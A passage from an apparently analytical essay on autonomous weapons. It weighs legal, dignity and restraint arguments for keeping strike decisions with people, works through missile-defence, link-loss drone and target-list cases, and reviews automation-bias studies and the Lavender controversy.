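The rules differ most when a machine picks the target. In the first case below, officers choose targets from the image-recognition system's list, as they do at the invented headquarters. In the second, a ship's gun automatically shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches. In the third, a drone with no link to its operator flies into a set area and attacks any tank it finds.

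Small changes in circumstances can move a weapon from one category to another. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. At launch the drones are semi-autonomous, because a person selected the formation. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one or whether that would count as choosing their own targets. A commander can avoid this uncertainty by having the drones abandon the attack if they do not find the formation.

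The table shows how each set of rules applies. The entries for China assume that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. The Geneva talks have no row because they have produced no rules so far.

| Rules | Recommended target list | Ship's missile defence | Drone that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war alone, which Russia considers sufficient | Allowed if each attack is lawful | Allowed if its use is lawful | Allowed if its use is lawful |
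| US Directive 3000.09 | Software probably not covered; no senior review for the semi-autonomous weapon that attacks | No senior review if a person supervises it | Senior approval needed twice, unless waived |
| British policy of 2022 | Allowed, since an officer decides | Allowed with supervision or preset limits | Allowed only if the preset limits amount to enough human involvement |
| Chinese paper of 2022 | Acceptable | Acceptable, since the crew can stop it | Acceptable unless it has all five features |
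| Red Cross proposal | Outside the proposed bans, since an officer selects the target | Allowed within limits and under supervision | Banned if unpredictable or aimed at people; otherwise hard to allow without a link |

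## The arguments for and against keeping lethal decisions with people

Most of the rules in force would allow some weapons to pick their own targets, so opponents of such weapons need arguments that go beyond the rules. Their three main arguments are that machines cannot make the judgements the law of war requires, that they offend the dignity of the people they kill, and that they never hold back out of mercy. Whether they also leave nobody responsible for a wrongful death depends largely on how the law assigns blame. Supporters reply that some attacks come too fast for a person to approve each response, and that an enemy can jam the communications link needed for approval.

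Keeping the decision with a person can mean that someone approves each strike. It can also mean that someone sets limits before launch, such as an area, a time period and a type of target, and the weapon then attacks without further approval. People often defend one of these with an argument that supports only the other.

### The argument from law

The legal argument has three premises:

1. Attackers have legal duties to tell civilians from military targets, avoid excessive harm and take precautions.
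2. These duties require judgement about the particular situation.
3. Machines lack that judgement.

Hardly anyone disputes the duties. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues that they require judgement, using the example of civilians who lose their protection from attack by joining in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose that protection only if their act is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Asaro contrasts this with chess, whose rules need no interpretation. A camera can detect a rifle, but the man holding it may be a fighter, a police officer or a hunter.

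Some targets need much less interpretation. A battle tank is a military object whoever drives it, and there are few civilians on the open sea. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, accepts that machines may do well in such places. But in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) points out that the person who chose a place without civilians has already made the distinction, so the machine does not have to. With this reply he defends the premise, but he also concedes that a person can exercise the judgement before launch.

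It is harder to decide in advance how much civilian harm would be excessive. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains a distinction drawn by Noel Sharkey, another critic of these weapons. Software might solve the "easy" problem of choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school. The "hard" problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies attacking near the school at all.

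A commander could do this weighing beforehand and give the weapon a maximum number of expected civilian deaths. But destroying a bridge may achieve little once an enemy column has crossed it, and a school that was empty at launch may fill up. Heyns adds that taking precautions may require a last-minute change of plan. The longer a weapon operates without contact, the less a commander can rely on the judgement made at launch.

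The premise that machines lack judgement depends on present technology. In 2014 a commission chaired by David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He now argues, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk in June 2026, that it should be possible to train an AI to act ethically. Commanders would set the weights it gives to military effect, civilian casualties and confidence in the identification, and a log would show how it applied them. But Omand offers no test results, and a log of the weights does not show that they lead to the right decision.

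People also break the law of war. Heyns calls human compliance "appallingly low" and argues that machines should be judged against people in the same situation, not against perfection. He suggests a test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell which attacks a machine directed. He thinks a machine that passed would still have to withstand closer scrutiny than the average soldier.

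Asaro replies that if a machine becomes better than people at recognising civilians, it should advise a person and leave the decision to them. That works when the person has time to consider the advice, but not when the link is down. It may still lead to deaths, because the person will sometimes overrule a machine that was right.

Asaro also makes a legal argument that better technology would not defeat. Commanders may delegate authority to use force to a subordinate, whom they must then supervise, but only because the subordinate can also bear responsibility. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so nobody can delegate that authority to it. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, answers that a commander who sets the targets and limits keeps the authority and delegates only the execution. This is convincing for a homing missile aimed at one ship, but much less so for a weapon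 that searches a province for a week, because the commander cannot know what it will find.

### The argument from dignity

Heyns would object to machines that choose human targets even if they were more accurate than any soldier. He argues that people keep their right to dignity even when the law of war allows an enemy to kill them. A killing respects that right only if someone who understands the value of a life has decided that taking it is necessary. A machine cannot understand that value, so it wrongs the person it kills even when that person is a lawful target. Human Rights Watch also objects that algorithms reduce people to data points. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that some governments have used the dignity argument in the Geneva talks.

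A critic can reply that it makes no difference to a dead soldier whether a person or a machine chose the target. Heyns answers that it matters to people while they are alive, because they would know that a machine might kill them and that they could not appeal to its humanity. The law already regulates how people may die. For instance, it prohibits some methods of execution even where the death penalty is lawful.

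A harder objection to answer is that mines and artillery do not understand the value of a life either. A shell kills whoever is in the target area, and the gunners may never see them. Opponents of autonomous weapons can reply that most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, and that a person decides where and when to fire artillery. Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, though not for every release of force. But a drone that a commander sends to a small area for ten minutes might then be as acceptable as the shell. Amanda Sharkey, who sees strong reasons for a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons are not the only weapons that offend dignity, and advises opponents not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

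Heyns also objects that programmers and commanders who activate a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance to kill people in a hypothetical situation, without knowing the facts at the moment of the attack. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which prevents a judge from considering the individual case. He also cites a German law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006, partly because it violated the dignity of the people on board.

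The comparison fits some weapons better than others. Legislators write a rule for every future case, whereas a commander who sends a drone after a column seen five minutes ago is deciding about a particular target. Heyns accepts a version of this. He imagines an enemy commander in a building with civilians, where the law might allow an air strike that flattened the building. He thinks a weapon that could enter and attack only the commander might be under meaningful human control, because a person chose the target, the space is confined and the attack follows soon after release. He would still want to know how often forces would misuse such a weapon elsewhere before allowing it.

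The dignity argument is weakest if autonomous weapons would save civilian lives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the objection that insisting on human control might preserve moral purity while allowing greater harm. Filler agrees that a commander who rejects a more precise system accepts avoidable deaths. Heyns replies that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives. But torture is wrong whoever does it, whereas the law already permits a soldier to kill an enemy combatant. The dignity argument therefore justifies a ban only if the difference between a human killer and a mechanical one outweighs the civilian lives the machine would save. Heyns denies that the choice is so simple, since machines will also make mistakes. His reply is reasonable while nobody has shown that autonomous weapons save lives, but it would be weaker if someone did.

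### The argument from restraint

In December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, caught up with a badly damaged American bomber. He could have shot it down and earned a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns uses the story to argue that people on a battlefield are protected both by the law and by the need for a human being who is willing to carry out the attack, and that an autonomous weapon removes the second protection.

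Critics of this argument point out that the same soldiers who show mercy also panic and take revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends autonomous weapons partly on these grounds. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to survive. A robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and fire only if someone fires at it. Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack it classifies as unlawful.

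Asaro replies that remote control already removes soldiers from danger, and so from much of the fear, without giving a machine the decision to kill. Human soldiers can also act as a check on a government, because a leader who wants a massacre needs many people to obey and some may refuse. Arkin's robot is cautious because someone programmed it to be, and a government could quickly change its programming. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that defenders of autonomous weapons idealise them, and that killing by machine becomes routine and erodes the moral constraints on those who order it.

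Engineers could program some restraint, for example by forbidding attacks on retreating vehicles, but only for situations they have thought of. More generally, Filler writes that machines do not seek revenge but cannot recognise mercy either.

Drones that share software can also all fail at once. Suppose 100 crews each make one attack a day, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle. They will make one mistake a day on average, and ten on the same day would be extremely rare. Now suppose 100 drones share software that works perfectly except on one day in a hundred, when unusual light triggers the same fault in all of them. The average is still one mistake a day, but all 100 happen on the same day. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists such failures "cascading at machine speed" among the military objections to these weapons.

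Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that engineers need to correct a software fault only once, whereas every new soldier has to learn the same lessons. Human mistakes can also spread through a force, for instance when a false rumour or an unlawful order reaches many units. But engineers can correct a fault only after someone notices it, and on an isolated network the correction may take months to arrive. A force can limit the damage by launching fewer weapons at a time and checking the results of the first ones.

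Machines on opposing sides may also react to each other. Asaro compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 9 per cent in the Dow Jones. A border incident could escalate similarly before either government knew about it. Human approval would slow the escalation, but so would a rule that stopped every weapon after its first attack until a person restarted it.

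According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, studies suggest that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can send autonomous systems instead of troops. But remotely controlled drones also keep troops out of danger, so requiring a person to approve each strike would do little to remove the incentive to start a conflict.

### Speed, jamming, numbers and rivals

Omand argues that the speed of events is already forcing people out of individual decisions, because radar may give only seconds of warning of a hypersonic missile. American officials have said much the same. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) quotes the general responsible for defending North American airspace, who told the Senate in 2020 that people should supervise such systems so that decisions could be made at "the speed of relevance". In 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, asked whether a person would always be in the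 loop, said, "I don't think that's possible anymore."

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would require immediate human evaluation and approval for engaging a target. They accept the delay this causes because, in their view, only people can assess proportionality and the risk to bystanders. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what happens during it. If an enemy truck drives away, the force can look for it again, but if a missile hits one of the force's own ships, the damage cannot be undone. Speed is therefore a much better argument for autonomous defence than for autonomous attack.

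The argument from jamming also applies to attacks, since a weapon that needs approval cannot strike if it loses its link. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* notes that AI can let a system operate where remote control is impossible, such as under water or under jamming. Better links solve only part of the problem. For example, a drone can trail a fibre-optic cable that no jammer can block, but the cable limits its range and can break.

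The number of drones is a weaker argument for letting them strike without human approval than it first appears. One person cannot fly 1,000 drones by hand, but approving strikes takes far fewer people than flying. If 300 drones found targets in the same ten minutes and each approval took one minute, 30 officers could handle them all. A force that can afford the drones can probably afford the officers, though the drones must be able to send them pictures.

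Finally, Omand argues that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that use lethal force with no person in the loop, and he sees no realistic chance of a treaty to ban them. He asks whether European countries can demand that their forces prepare to fight such enemies without similar weapons. He gives no source for the claim about Russia and China, and the evidence for the best-known public example, a Russian drone, comes from Ukrainian intelligence. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, describes an opposing view that security depends first on respecting legal and moral principles, which nobody may reinterpret to stay ahead in an arms race.

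Asaro also rejects the idea that these weapons are inevitable. He argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not end the use of those weapons, but made them less profitable to produce and more politically damaging to use. Both sides have a point. A rival's swarm is a good reason to have defences that can react in time, but it does not justify copying every way the rival uses autonomy, because a drone that attacks the wrong vehicles does little to help the side that launched it.

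### Deciding at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that last-second approval is least reliable in combat, where the stakes are highest, and that the important human decisions come earlier. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a patrol or drone then spots one. The operator has to judge the van by its movements, its timing and what is nearby.

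Santoro argues that if these clues follow a pattern a person can use, engineers can put them into a model, and if they don't, the operator is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing anyone. Every method also has to balance missed threats against attacks on innocent people. Suppose 2,000 white vans pass and one carries a bomb. A strict setting might have a 60 per cent chance of catching the bomb and wrongly attack one innocent van in 10,000, for an average of about 0.2 vans wrongly attacked. A looser setting might have a 90 per cent chance of catching the bomb but wrongly attack one innocent van in 500, or about four vans. Santoro thinks this choice belongs to doctrine and political leaders, and that tired operators should not make it differently each day.

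Under his plan, people in the field would still watch the system for signs that it was failing as a whole, but would not approve individual strikes. DiNapoli also wants control at several stages, including development. He argues that whether a person is "in the loop" depends on where one draws the loop. The driver of a car with adaptive cruise control is in the loop for the journey but only on the loop for the car's speed. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes directives that commanders would give in advance.

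Santoro expects the objection that combat is too varied for any model to learn. He replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on large amounts of data, one person under pressure is unlikely to do better. This is a good reply if the person has the same information as the model and has to act at once. But a person with even a few minutes can ask another unit to look, or hold fire. Engineers can train a model to hold back when it is unsure, but a model may be confident and wrong. Filler gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities that flags ordinary behaviour in the countryside as hostile. The algorithm works as designed, but people die because nobody asked whether it was suited to rural areas.

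Monitoring the whole system also detects faults late. If a fault makes one strike in ten wrong and the monitor needs three confirmed mistakes to recognise a pattern, the force will have made 30 strikes on average by then. Detection will take longer if nobody examines what the strikes hit.

Asaro shares Santoro's concern about bad approval, writing that a poorly trained person who has to approve targets rapidly from a screen may be no better than an automaton. But he concludes that designing such a system is irresponsible, and that the approver needs time, training and information. The two positions are compatible whenever there is time for a commander to set the balance between errors in advance and for an officer to refuse an individual strike.

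### A missile salvo with seconds to react

Eight anti-ship missiles approach a warship at 300 metres a second, just above the waves. The ship's radar detects them at 24 kilometres, so the crew has 80 seconds before impact. If approving each shot takes ten seconds, approving eight shots takes all 80. Against missiles three times as fast, the crew has 27 seconds, enough for two approvals.

The captain can still decide when to switch the defences to automatic and what they may shoot at. The captain might restrict them to objects flying low and fast towards the ship from one direction, which would exclude airliners at cruising height. The captain separates military targets from civilian ones mainly by setting these limits.

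None of the three arguments gives much reason to require human approval for each shot in missile defence. Shooting down a missile violates no one's dignity, and holding fire out of mercy would only endanger the crew. Even Asaro, who wants a human decision in every use of lethal force, would let negotiators consider an exemption for missile defence. The main danger is that the system mistakes something else for a missile, but people misidentify targets too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had a few minutes to identify an aircraft and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

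The case changes if the attackers include boats with people on board. This could easily happen in Omand's example of a British or French warship facing a swarm of drones, perhaps in the Strait of Hormuz, because fishing boats also use those waters. The captain could let the automatic system fire at missiles and drones but require approval before it fires at any boat.

### A drone that loses its link after launch

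A drone takes off to attack a group of enemy tanks, and jamming cuts its link before the operator has approved the strike. Its designers and the commander have three options for what it does next:

| Option | What the drone does | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies to a safe point without attacking | No strike without approval | The enemy can stop every attack by jamming |
| Wait | Circles or lands until the link returns or power runs low | A person can still decide, with new information | The drone may be shot down, or the link may never return |
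| Strike within limits | Attacks only a set type of target, in a set area, before a set time | Works despite jamming | Nobody can call it off |

Waiting is best if the jamming comes and goes, and a drone can wait until its battery falls to a set level and then return. Neither option helps a unit that the tanks are about to overrun, so that unit's commander will want the drone to strike.

The quality of that decision depends on the limits. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its starting point after 10 minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. Doubling the time to 20 minutes quadruples the area to about 314 square kilometres, and the commander's knowledge of who is in it is also older.

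The limit on place affects civilians most directly. Suppose the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and its errors are independent. It has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake in an area where it sees 200 civilian vehicles, and a 0.5 per cent chance where it sees five. The software is the same in both areas, so the difference comes entirely from the commander's choice of area.

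The limit on target type should exclude anything with a common civilian equivalent, so a tank is a better choice than a lorry. A drone that can identify a tank may still fail to detect that the crew is trying to surrender, and attacking them would then be unlawful. Designers can program the drone to abort if it detects people outside the vehicle, but it may miss them.

Once the link is lost, nobody is in or on the loop. A human can still be in command if the commander decided in advance to use force within set limits and answers for the result. Asaro would disagree, because he requires a specific human decision for each use of force. Heyns might accept a drone that struck a particular target soon after launch, but would be less likely to accept one that chose among many people or vehicles.

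The most defensible view is that setting limits on a drone's attack counts as command only when those limits are narrow. A commander who allows attacks on one tank group, in 5 square kilometres of evacuated farmland, for ten minutes, knows roughly what will happen and can judge whether it is lawful. One who allows attacks on any military vehicle within 50 kilometres for six hours does not know who will be there. The commander should also have considered in advance that the link to the drone might fail. If the drone then strikes only because its manufacturer made that the default, nobody with authority decided on the attack. The default should therefore be to return, with a strike possible only if the commander selects it for that mission.

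### A target list with hours to spare

Officers at the invented headquarters have accepted twelve of the launchers that the image-recognition system recommended for attack at dawn. Dawn is ten hours away, so they have 50 minutes for each launcher. They can ask for new images, check whether families sleep nearby, or take a launcher off the list because a later attack would endanger fewer people.

The arguments for delegation barely apply here. No missile is arriving, the headquarters can reach its weapons, and a few officers can handle twelve targets. A rival whose machine approved the same list in one second would gain little, since both attacks would begin at dawn. Santoro's criticism of last-second approval doesn't apply either, because it concerns an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. Busy officers may not use the time available, but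 the headquarters should at least give them the chance.

An officer who approves a strike in the evening is also deciding in advance. By dawn a launcher may have moved, or refugees may have camped beside it. An officer who approved the strike ten hours earlier may know less about the place than the drone commander who set limits five minutes before launch. The officers therefore need to check each target again shortly before the attack, and someone must be able to cancel it.

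### Which arguments require approval of each strike

Under the legal argument, a person must approve each strike where civilians are present or the target's value may change. Elsewhere, it is often enough for a commander to set limits on the place, the time and the type of target. Better technology may make these limits enough in more places, but commanders should ask for test results from similar conditions before relying on it.

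The dignity argument leads to different conclusions depending on who makes it. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* observes that some such arguments support particularly strict readings of human control. Asaro's does, because he wants a person to consider every use of lethal force. Heyns's version can be satisfied by a human decision about a particular target shortly before the attack. Neither version gives much reason to have a person approve shots at missiles or uncrewed drones.

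The best reason to have a person approve each strike on people is that the person may show restraint. Mercy is a response to what someone sees at the time, so nobody can exercise it fully in advance. The danger of a fault spreading through a fleet is instead a reason to limit how many weapons a force launches at once and how long they operate.

Speed and jamming justify replacing a person's approval with limits set in advance only where there is no time or no link to get that approval. A force that buys weapons for the hardest cases may be tempted to use the same settings in easy ones. A person should therefore normally approve each strike on people. A commander who departs from this rule should have to show that approval is impossible and that the limits are narrow enough to predict whom the weapon will attack. If the limits are too broad for that, the weapon should return or wait, even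 though the enemy may escape.

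## Making sure the person really decides

Requiring a person to approve each strike protects nobody if that person approves everything on the screen. Approval usually becomes a formality because of ordinary working conditions. Officers receive more recommendations than they have time to examine, and can often check them only against the picture the software has already marked. They may also feel pressure to agree, because their commander wants targets and they have to explain a refusal but not an approval. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement can become procedural when an organisation links success to the speed and scale of its targeting.

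Armed forces buy this software partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in a US Army corps, using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. A smaller staff leaves fewer people who might question a target.

### What 1,000 recommendations a day require

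The number of officers the invented headquarters needs for its 1,000 daily recommendations depends on how long they look at each one:

| Time for each recommendation | Officer-hours a day | Officers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |

These figures assume that officers do nothing else and take no breaks. If each officer works five days a week, ten-minute reviews need about 30 officers.

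If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, as in the headquarters' own test, a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors passes 70 of them, and one who catches 90 per cent passes 10, though both are in the loop. A careful reviewer can also do harm by rejecting real launchers, so judging reviewers only by the errors they catch encourages them to reject everything.

The headquarters will attack only a few of the vehicles on the list, so it does not have to either limit every check to 20 seconds or assign 21 officers. One officer can first look at each of the 1,000 vehicles for 20 seconds and pick out 100 that might be worth attacking. Each of those then gets a ten-minute check. The two stages take 22 hours of work in total, which requires three officers. The first look will miss some real launchers, but no attack can follow from it alone.

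### Experiments on following the machine

Experiments have found both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

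People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make officers rely on the software more than they would with no course.

But the percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. They were also civilians with nothing at stake.

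In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

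The researchers also classified about 45 per cent of trials in each group as algorithm aversion, meaning that participants rejected good advice, but this is probably too high. They counted 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included cadets whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to reject. The 8.3 per cent may be too low for the same reason, since a cadet who made the same mistake as the AI would count as having resisted its advice.

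The comparison does not prove that military training made the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools, and the cadets took it three years later. Cadets are also not yet serving officers, and a 12-minute survey cannot show how people behave at the end of a long shift.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 test of 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a simulated remote gun and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on how often the trainees decided correctly. In one set of clips, they did worse when the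 person carried a camera instead of a rifle, making errors that a correct label could have prevented.

The researchers had told the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The trainees could also look for the weapon themselves, whereas an officer studying a grey shape under a net can see much less. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

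The best evidence from military personnel comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, describes two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting system. They involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

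This kind of comparison shows which source people trust more, but not how many wrong recommendations they would catch, because someone can trust software slightly less than an analyst and still approve too many from both. Participants also know they are in an experiment, and they have no commander waiting for their targets.

These results count against the idea that soldiers simply obey a computer. They are weaker evidence about an officer who has used a system for months and seldom seen it fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. More accurate software could therefore lead officers to miss more errors. If the software's errors fell from 100 a day to 20, but officers relaxed and caught 30 per cent of them instead of 90, they would miss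 14 a day instead of 10.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often serving officers accept wrong advice from a language model. The analysts in the Brazilian pilot by Dantas and colleagues worked without the models. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that American officials were enthusiastic about a series of exercises with people and AI, although some of the software's proposals were bad or nonsensical. After several years of US Army trials, *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) calls the effect of such tools on human decisions unexplored.

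Language models could be harder to supervise than image recognition because their wrong answers often sound as plausible as their right ones. An official at one AI company worried that the company had never validated its model for compiling target lists, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026). Until someone tests this, officers at the headquarters should not count a model's summary as evidence for a strike unless they have opened the original report.

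### The Patriot and Lavender cases

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in its equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to the units' practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

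The two accidents show that trained crews can fail to correct a machine in combat, but not how often crews did correct it. It is also hard to separate misplaced trust from faulty equipment and bad procedures as causes. General distrust of the machine would not be a safe remedy. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the cruiser Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

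The best-known recent case is Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published an investigation based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, summarises the main claims and the dispute over them. Officers reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds and treated them like the work of a human analyst. The target list reportedly had 37,000 names and an error rate of 10 per cent. A second program then warned when a suspect had returned home, according to Responsible Statecraft, so an officer who had checked only the name would not have considered who else was in the house.

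The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It insisted that its systems help analysts rather than replace them, and described the published figures as "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the account of decisions made within seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, longer reviews alone would have changed little, because officers who followed the rules carefully would still have approved people as targets on weak evidence.

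A large army could find the staff to review 37,000 names, whether officers spent 20 seconds on each (206 hours in total) or ten minutes (about 6,200 hours). The size of the list therefore does not show how carefully it was reviewed, and outsiders would need the logs to learn how long officers spent and what they looked at. The Cove argues that the Israeli procedure was either inadequate for the pace of work or too poorly documented to withstand an independent review.

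### Design choices for the review

Nobody appears to have tested a complete review procedure in a working headquarters, so most of the measures below are based on reasoning and on research into individual parts of the problem.

A minimum review time stops officers from approving targets by reflex. It should apply only to approvals, so that an officer who sees a school bus can reject the recommendation at once. But a timer guarantees only that the officer waited. Headquarters could also require the officer to open the original image and at least one other source before the approve button works, though a determined officer can open those without examining them.

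Asking officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's gives them a chance to think independently, and shows how often the machine changes their minds. Horowitz and Kahn recorded a first answer from everyone, so their experiment cannot show whether recording one reduces automation bias. At the headquarters, the first judgement is not fully independent if officers see only images that the system has selected, because they know it found something in each one. Staff can reduce this problem by removing the system's marks and mixing in the 50 images a day that they already check for missed vehicles. This also tests whether officers still notice launchers that the system did not point out.

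Displaying sources and doubts gives the officer something to question. The Israeli experiments support this practice, as does the cadets' response to information about testing. Useful details include the date of the image, other reports that agree or disagree, and the most likely alternative identification, such as a farm vehicle. A score of 0.94 alone is less useful because it can't be read as a 94 per cent chance of being right unless testers have checked this. Dantas and colleagues store a document title and page number with every passage their system retrieves, so an analyst can look it up.

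The same display should make clear whether a person or a program produced each piece of information. The NZ Herald reports that senior Israeli leaders received intelligence without being told how it was derived. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The display should therefore show a few facts the officer can check and leave out long arguments for the machine's conclusion.

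A second reviewer helps most when both reviewers are careful and neither knows what the other decided. If each independently catches 90 per cent of errors, one of 100 wrong recommendations gets past both. If each catches 30 per cent, 49 get past both, compared with 10 for a single careful reviewer. In practice, two reviewers will often miss the same errors because they are looking at the same blurred image, for example. Each may also rely on the other to be thorough. Giving the second reviewer a different source, such as radio intercepts instead of the image, makes them less likely to make the same mistakes.

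The right to refuse without penalty addresses the pressure to agree. The Cove reminds Australian commanders that they can say no, but a reminder is not enough if refusal takes a paragraph of explanation and approval takes one click. Both should require an equally short written reason. Superiors should not count approved strikes when they assess an officer for promotion. Refusals can be mistaken, and a delay can get the force's own soldiers killed, so a commander needs the power to overrule one. The commander should do this in their own name, with the refusal on record, and should not simply pass the target to a more compliant officer.

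A daily cap on recommendations keeps the workload within what officers can examine. Suppose the headquarters has five officers who can each concentrate on reviews for six hours of a shift, or 30 hours in all. The first look at the full list takes 5.6 of those hours. If two officers then spend ten minutes each on every remaining target, the team has time for 73 a day.

Shereshevsky gives another reason to limit the number. A human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might generate 50 in a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Software removes that limit, so destruction could grow greatly even if every attack were lawful. He and Yuval Shany discuss allowing strikes based on such software only against high-value targets, or presuming the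 strikes illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm. He acknowledges that this could tempt the other side to place its forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether a force without the software would destroy less.

The main objection to a ceiling is that the 74th target may be the launcher that fires the next day. Officers therefore need to be able to move urgent targets up the queue, and the commander should see how many targets remain unreviewed. The software alone should not select the 73 that officers examine, because it may rank targets that are easy to recognise above those that matter most.

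Some decisions cannot wait for any of this. The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's system, and a legal officer who has 30 of those seconds to give advice. In its draft procedures for such cases, the operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the model's identity and the origin of the data, and the commander repeats each one. The legal officer asks set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The procedures are untested, and crews could end up reciting them without thinking. But they would at least force someone to notice when there is no independent evidence. At the headquarters, that should normally rule out the strike, because its targets can wait.

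### How isolation limits checking

On a connected computer, an officer who doubts a recommendation can check a commercial satellite image, a public map, local news or a video that a resident posted that morning. Any of these might show that a supposed depot has become a shelter. Inside the Secret enclave, the officer can check them only if someone has brought them in.

The remaining sources are less independent than they look. For example, the image-recognition system marks a launcher, an analyst mentions it in a report, and the language model later cites that report in a summary. An officer who consults all three may believe that three sources agree, although they all depend on one picture. Every report should record whether its information came from the system, and the review screen should count such reports as one source.

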